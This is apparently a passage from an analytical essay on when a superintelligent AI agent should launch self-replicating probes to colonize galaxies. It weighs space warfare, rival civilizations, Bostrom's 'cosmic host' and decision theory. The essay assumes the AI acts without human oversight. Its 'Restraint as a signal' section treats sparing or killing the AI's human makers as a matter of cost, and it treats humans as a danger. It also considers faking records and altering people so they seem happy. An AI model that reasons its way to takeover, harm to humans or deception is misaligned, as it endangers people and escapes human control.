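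The loss from delay depends on the assumption that whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. Sandberg based this assumption on the defender's ability to burn what it holds. The AI researcher Beren Millidge reached a similar conclusion by studying weapons. In his essay *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), he imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, 2.5 million light years away. Each side commands the energy of its whole galaxy and has the best technology that known physics allows.

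The attacker could use lasers. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who went through Millidge's analysis in 2026, estimates that beams from stars across a galaxy could together deliver 10^35 watts to a single planet. That would blow the Earth apart within a few milliseconds, without warning. But the attacker has to aim using light that left the target 2.5 million years ago, and its beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. By then, a habitat that wandered at 10 kilometres a second could be anywhere within about 170 light years of where the attacker saw it. The lasers would therefore destroy planets and structures built around stars but miss nearly everything that kept wandering.

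Projectiles can steer towards a moving target, but they are slower than light. One that left Andromeda at 90 per cent of the speed of light would arrive nearly 280,000 years after the light from its launch. The defender can make it miss with a slight push while it is still far enough away, using far less energy than the launch took. Wiblin also suggests spreading dust along the likely approaches, which should work well against small, fast probes.

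An invasion fleet would have to brake. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes Millidge's point that a braking fleet's exhaust points toward the defenders and would probably be visible to them for thousands of years. Braking with magnetic sails would also give off radiation in every direction. The attacker would therefore use more resources than it could hope to gain. In Wiblin's example, even a machine that wanted only paperclips would end up with more of them by staying in its own galaxy.

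Such defences take time to build, so a newly claimed galaxy might be easy to seize. Suppose a civilization needs 200,000 years to spread through a galaxy and fortify it, and both fronts move at half the speed of light. On the direct line between the two homes, the agent would reach any galaxy more than 50,000 light years on its own side of the border at least 200,000 years before its rival. Large galaxies are usually much further apart than 50,000 light years, so few of them would be easy to seize.

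The assumption is weaker when the invader wants something other than resources. If it believes that the agent is filling its galaxies with suffering, a threat to burn them may not deter it. Wiblin thinks such an attacker could often get what it wanted with fewer resources by bargaining, and that the war would be visible enough to bring in third parties. But a third party 100 million light years away would need at least 200 million years to see the war and get there.

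A large technological lead could also defeat the defender. Millidge's result holds for two sides that are equally capable and equally wary. A rival that had been industrial for hundreds of millions of years longer might send more projectiles than the defender could deflect, or disable the defender before it could burn anything. A young civilization that keeps everything around fixed stars is open to a surprise attack even from an equal.

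While it waits, the agent is in that position. But if it waits 10,000 years, only rivals within 5,000 light years could attack in that time in response to anything it does. A more distant rival might have noticed life on Earth long ago, but nobody has attacked in the past billion years, though our survival is only weak evidence here, as it was for vacuum decay. The agent could also put copies of itself into random orbits around the sun. Wiblin thinks that even humans could do this for their own civilization within a thousand years.

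Fear of attack might make an expanding civilization hide. Reiss and Feng (2025), in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, consider passenger ships so fast that 10,000 years pass outside for each year on board. A 100-kilogram rock would hit such a ship with about the energy of the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs. The ship could not dodge an obstacle it had only just noticed, because passengers would not survive so sharp a turn. A planet of hunter-gatherers could also become a spacefaring enemy within about a year of ship time. Reiss and Feng see this as a strong motive for staying hidden, but also for sending probes to destroy possible enemies first, which would be a reason for haste. Neither motive applies very well to an agent that sends probes without passengers and can tolerate losing most of them.

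The prospect of meeting a capable neighbour gives the agent more to check before launching. A flaw in its colonies' defences would hardly matter in an empty universe but could be fatal where its territory meets a rival's. If this doubles the starting risk from 10 to 20 per cent, and the safety time is 1,000 years, the agent should wait about 700 years longer. If the fronts would meet after 488 million years, rivals would otherwise shorten its wait by 2,700 years, so the added risk cancels about a quarter of that reduction.

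### If the stronger side takes everything

Suppose defence fails, and when two fronts meet, the stronger side takes both territories. If strength depends on the number of galaxies held, launching first could decide who wins everything. If two civilizations each launch at a random time within the same 500 million years, a year's delay lowers the agent's chance of being first by an average of about 4 parts in a billion of that chance. That is close to the 3 parts in a billion it would lose if each side kept what it reached first and the fronts met after 488 million years. A tiny lead could now win everything, but the two launch dates are very unlikely to be close enough for a small delay to matter.

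The pressure to expand early grows if many civilizations compete and one of them ends up with everything. With n contenders, the yearly loss is n divided by 500 million, so ten contenders raise it to 20 parts in a billion. An agent with a safety time of 1,000 years should then accept a risk of 2 in 100,000.

An agent that was certain to lose would still want to hold its galaxies for as long as it could. The number of galaxies multiplied by the years it holds them grows roughly with the fourth power of T, the time before the meeting. If the agent lost everything at the meeting, each year of delay would reduce this total by a fraction of about 2/T, which is again about 4 parts in a billion when T is 488 million years.

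If strength comes from technology, extra research before the launch might help the agent win. But it can continue the research after the launch and send the results to its colonies by radio or laser. It only needs to delay the launch for results that the probes could not safely receive later.

### Restraint as a signal

An agent may be able to influence what its future neighbours think of it. If it spares the people who built it and lets them flourish, a civilization that meets it later might conclude that it tolerates weaker beings and plans far ahead, and might be more willing to trade with it. If it kills them, it can never undo that, and it might later meet a superintelligence that is still loyal to its own makers and takes the killing as a warning.

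The agent loses almost nothing through this kind of restraint. If the fronts move at half the speed of light and meet after 488 million years, the agent ends up with roughly 65,000 galaxies. Leaving the solar system to humans would reduce that total about as much as delaying expansion by a third of a second, and leaving them the whole Milky Way would reduce it about as much as a delay of 5,000 years.

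Sparing one star takes so few resources that it is weak evidence of an agent's character. A signal separates patient agents from ruthless ones only if the ruthless ones would have to give up too much to send it, and even a ruthless agent could spare one star. It might also use fewer resources by killing everyone and keeping convincing records. A neighbour at the border would see the solar system as it was about 240 million years earlier, and would get most of its other information from the agent. Even if inspectors visited and found people who seemed happy, the agent might have altered them to seem that way. If neighbours expect this kind of fraud, they will ignore the evidence, and the agent then has no reason to provide it honestly.

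Alien superintelligences might not care how the agent treats its humans, just as governments seldom ask how a neighbouring country treats its bees before signing a trade agreement. The agent might also see the humans as a danger, since they could build a second superintelligence.

Two machines could perhaps inspect each other's programs instead of relying on reputation. But each would have to expose its weaknesses to the other, and the more advanced one might be able to show a fake copy of its program.

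Waiting is an even weaker signal than mercy. A neighbour could estimate when the agent launched by tracing its expansion front back, but could not tell how long the agent had been able to launch before then, so nobody would know that it had spent 10,000 years on checks.

However, neighbours could see how the agent's colonies behaved, including whether the probes stopped at settled galaxies and whether the colonies kept agreements about the border. The agent could also leave an empty strip between the two territories. Giving up the outermost 1 per cent of its radius would reduce its territory by 3 per cent, as much as a delay of about 10 million years would. This would be a much more convincing sacrifice than sparing one star, though the neighbour might simply take the strip. Reputation is therefore a reason to take the time to get the probes' conduct right before they leave, but not a reason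 to wait just to be seen waiting.

### Norms among distant civilizations

Neighbours might expect a superintelligence to do more than behave well where their territories meet. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning one or more beings whose preferences and agreements prevail at the largest scale of existence. Its members could be galactic civilizations, superintelligences, gods, or whoever is running our world if it is a computer simulation. His argument does not depend on aliens within reach. He considers it far from certain, and arguably not even likely, that the observable universe contains any, but an infinite universe would contain infinitely many civilizations, and a multiverse could too.

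Such beings could come to share norms by developing similar values as they advance, or by negotiating if they are in contact. Those that never meet might still predict one another's choices and take them into account. For instance, a distant civilization could decide to favour the agent's goals in its own region if it predicted that the agent would behave well here. This would give the civilization some influence over a place it could never visit.

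Bostrom thinks we would have both selfish and moral reasons to respect these norms. If everyone else in a shared sleeping compartment wants the window open, a traveller should probably leave it open, even if strong enough to shut it. The host's members may also understand morality better than we do, since they know more about almost everything else. So any superintelligence we build should be modest and cooperative, and should perhaps use only a permitted share of the resources within its reach. Bostrom suggests that the host might judge how the agent reached its decision as well as the decision itself, and warns that "Game theory may be morally suspect." The host might therefore think worse of an agent merely for calculating exactly how much risk to accept for the sake of territory.

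This has less bearing on when to launch. Bostrom tentatively suggests that the host would not mind the passage of time itself, since a century is negligible on an astronomical scale. The host would mainly dislike delays that made it likely that nobody here would ever build a superintelligence. A six-month pause by a developer with a year's lead therefore seems safer than a six-month worldwide ban, which could become permanent. Once one exists, that worry is gone, and the host may care most about whether the superintelligence is cooperative and easily satisfied. Most people would rather be sure of one galaxy than have a 1 per cent chance of a hundred, and an agent with similar tastes would leave more for others and have little reason to race them.

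The argument needs five assumptions. Other advanced civilizations must exist and reason in a way we would recognize. They must also be able to coordinate, have lasting preferences about distant places, and have a claim on our obedience. Finally, the agent must be able to find out what they want. If each assumption had an even chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold would be about 3 per cent.

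Several of these reasons are open to doubt. Some civilizations may have no interest in what happens elsewhere. Neighbours could check each other's behaviour only near their border, so they could hardly enforce rules about what happened deep inside each other's territory. A rule that a much stronger civilization imposed by force would give the agent a reason to obey, but not the kind of moral reason that Bostrom has in mind. And the agent may not be able to work out by pure thought what a particular set of aliens prefers, or even whether they exist.

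Cooperative civilizations might favour caution and reversible steps, which would count against an early launch because nobody can recall self-copying probes from distant galaxies. But they might instead want someone to fill empty space quickly, before a worse civilization does, or want nobody to settle it. An agent that finds opposite norms equally likely has no reason to change its plans because of them.

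### Choosing for everyone who reasons alike

An agent might have a reason to wait even if its neighbours never learned of it. Suppose two exact copies of one agent sit in separate rooms and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets three galaxies, and if both defect, each gets one. If only one defects, it gets four and the other gets none.

Causal decision theory tells an agent to choose the act with the best effects. Nothing done in one room affects the other, and defecting gets an agent one more galaxy than cooperating whatever its copy does, so both copies defect and get one galaxy each. Evidential decision theory tells the agent to choose the act that would be the best news. Since an exact copy will almost certainly make the same choice, cooperating is evidence that the agent will get three galaxies, and defecting is evidence that it will get one. Functional decision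 theory also recommends cooperating, because both copies run the same procedure and the agent should choose the output of that procedure that leads to the best result.

The two need not be exact copies. In this example, evidential decision theory recommends cooperating if they are more than two-thirds likely to make the same choice. The threshold is higher in the launch dilemma between civilizations. Given the gains and losses worked out earlier for launching after 10,400 or 13,100 years, the agent should choose the longer wait only if its neighbours are more than about 87 per cent likely to choose as it does.

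It needs to be that sure only because those are the only two dates on offer. If it can pick any date, weaker similarity should delay it by part of the difference. Let c be the extra time it should expect its neighbours to wait, on average, for each extra year that it decides to wait itself. The border moves only by the difference between the two delays, so the yearly loss in the stopping rule becomes about

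r × (1 − c) + r₀ × c

where r₀ is the loss with no rivals, about 0.2 parts in a billion. The table shows the accepted risk and the length of the wait when the fronts would meet after 488 million years and the starting risk is 10 per cent.

| Link with neighbours' choices, c | Safety time 1,000 years | Safety time 1 million years | Safety time 10 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 in a million, after 10,400 years | 0.3 per cent, after 3.5 million years | 3 per cent, after 12 million years |
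| 0.5 | 1.6 in a million, after 11,000 years | 0.16 per cent, after 4.1 million years | 1.6 per cent, after 18 million years |
| 0.9 | 5 in 10 million, after 12,200 years | 0.05 per cent, after 5.3 million years | 0.5 per cent, after 30 million years |
| 1 | 2 in 10 million, after 13,100 years | 0.02 per cent, after 6.2 million years | 0.2 per cent, after 39 million years |

If c is 1, the agent waits as long as it would with no rivals at all. Nobody knows what c should be for superintelligences built by different species. They would face the same physics and much the same decision, and good reasoners may tend to reason alike. But they would have different makers and could have different goals and decision theories, and even small differences might break the link between their choices.

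A causal decision theorist would set c to zero and could add that the neighbours may have launched hundreds of millions of years ago. Under evidential decision theory, even a past choice can count, as long as the agent does not know what it was. If the agent learned exactly how long a neighbour had waited, its own choice would give it no further evidence about that neighbour, and it would lose its evidential reason to wait for that neighbour's sake. Some versions of functional decision theory would still give it a reason to do so.

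The same reasoning could extend to civilizations too far away ever to meet. Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in 2017, and it is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds. Suppose the agent can help B with little effort, B can do the same for C, and C for the agent. None of them can repay its helper, but if all three reason alike, each does better by helping. In a big enough universe there could be a vast number of such agents, so even a weak link between the agent's decision and each of theirs might add up.

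If the agent's choices are linked to those of agents that share its goals, the link can favour hurrying. The agent's own haste is then evidence that the others are also hurrying and winning territory for those goals from neighbours with different ones. Cooperation is worthwhile only if the agent's choice is linked closely enough to the choices of agents with different goals. Evidential reasoning also gives extra weight to crowded universes, which raises r even as the link with those agents lowers it.

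### How much waiting these reasons justify

If the fronts would meet after 488 million years, the agent loses about 3 parts in a million of its territory by waiting an extra thousand years. Suppose a badly designed border defence could make it lose a tenth of that territory. The extra wait would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of such a loss by more than about 3 in 100,000. If the fronts would meet after only 19 million years, the wait would have to lower the chance by about 80 in 100,000. This reason for waiting needs no unusual theory of choice, because better defences cause better results.

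The same calculation applies to the risk that colonies behave badly and provoke a war. The agent can again reason causally, since neighbours would see what the colonies did and respond. The benefit of showing mercy to its makers depends on whether anyone would believe the evidence of it, but the agent could keep the solar system safe for them without noticeably delaying the launch.

Norms could matter much more if they existed and the host punished those who broke them. If the chance of this is 3 per cent and a tenth of the territory is at stake, obeying the norms would justify a delay of about a million years, assuming the agent knows that they favour waiting. Some of the host's influence would come from contact or force, which a causal decision theorist can take into account, but its influence over regions it can never reach depends largely on the same disputed reasoning as cooperation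 between copies.

Correlated choice gives a causal decision theorist no reason to wait. An agent unsure which theory was right might weight each by its probability. If it gave evidential decision theory a 10 per cent chance of being right, and thought c would be 0.5 in that case, it should wait about 50 years longer with a safety time of 1,000 years, and about 500,000 years longer with a safety time of 10 million years. It might instead argue that more is at stake if evidential decision theory is right, because its choice would then be evidence about what countless similar agents do. Even a small chance that the theory is right could then outweigh everything else. But the agent would first have to decide how to compare the stakes under two theories that disagree about what a choice achieves.
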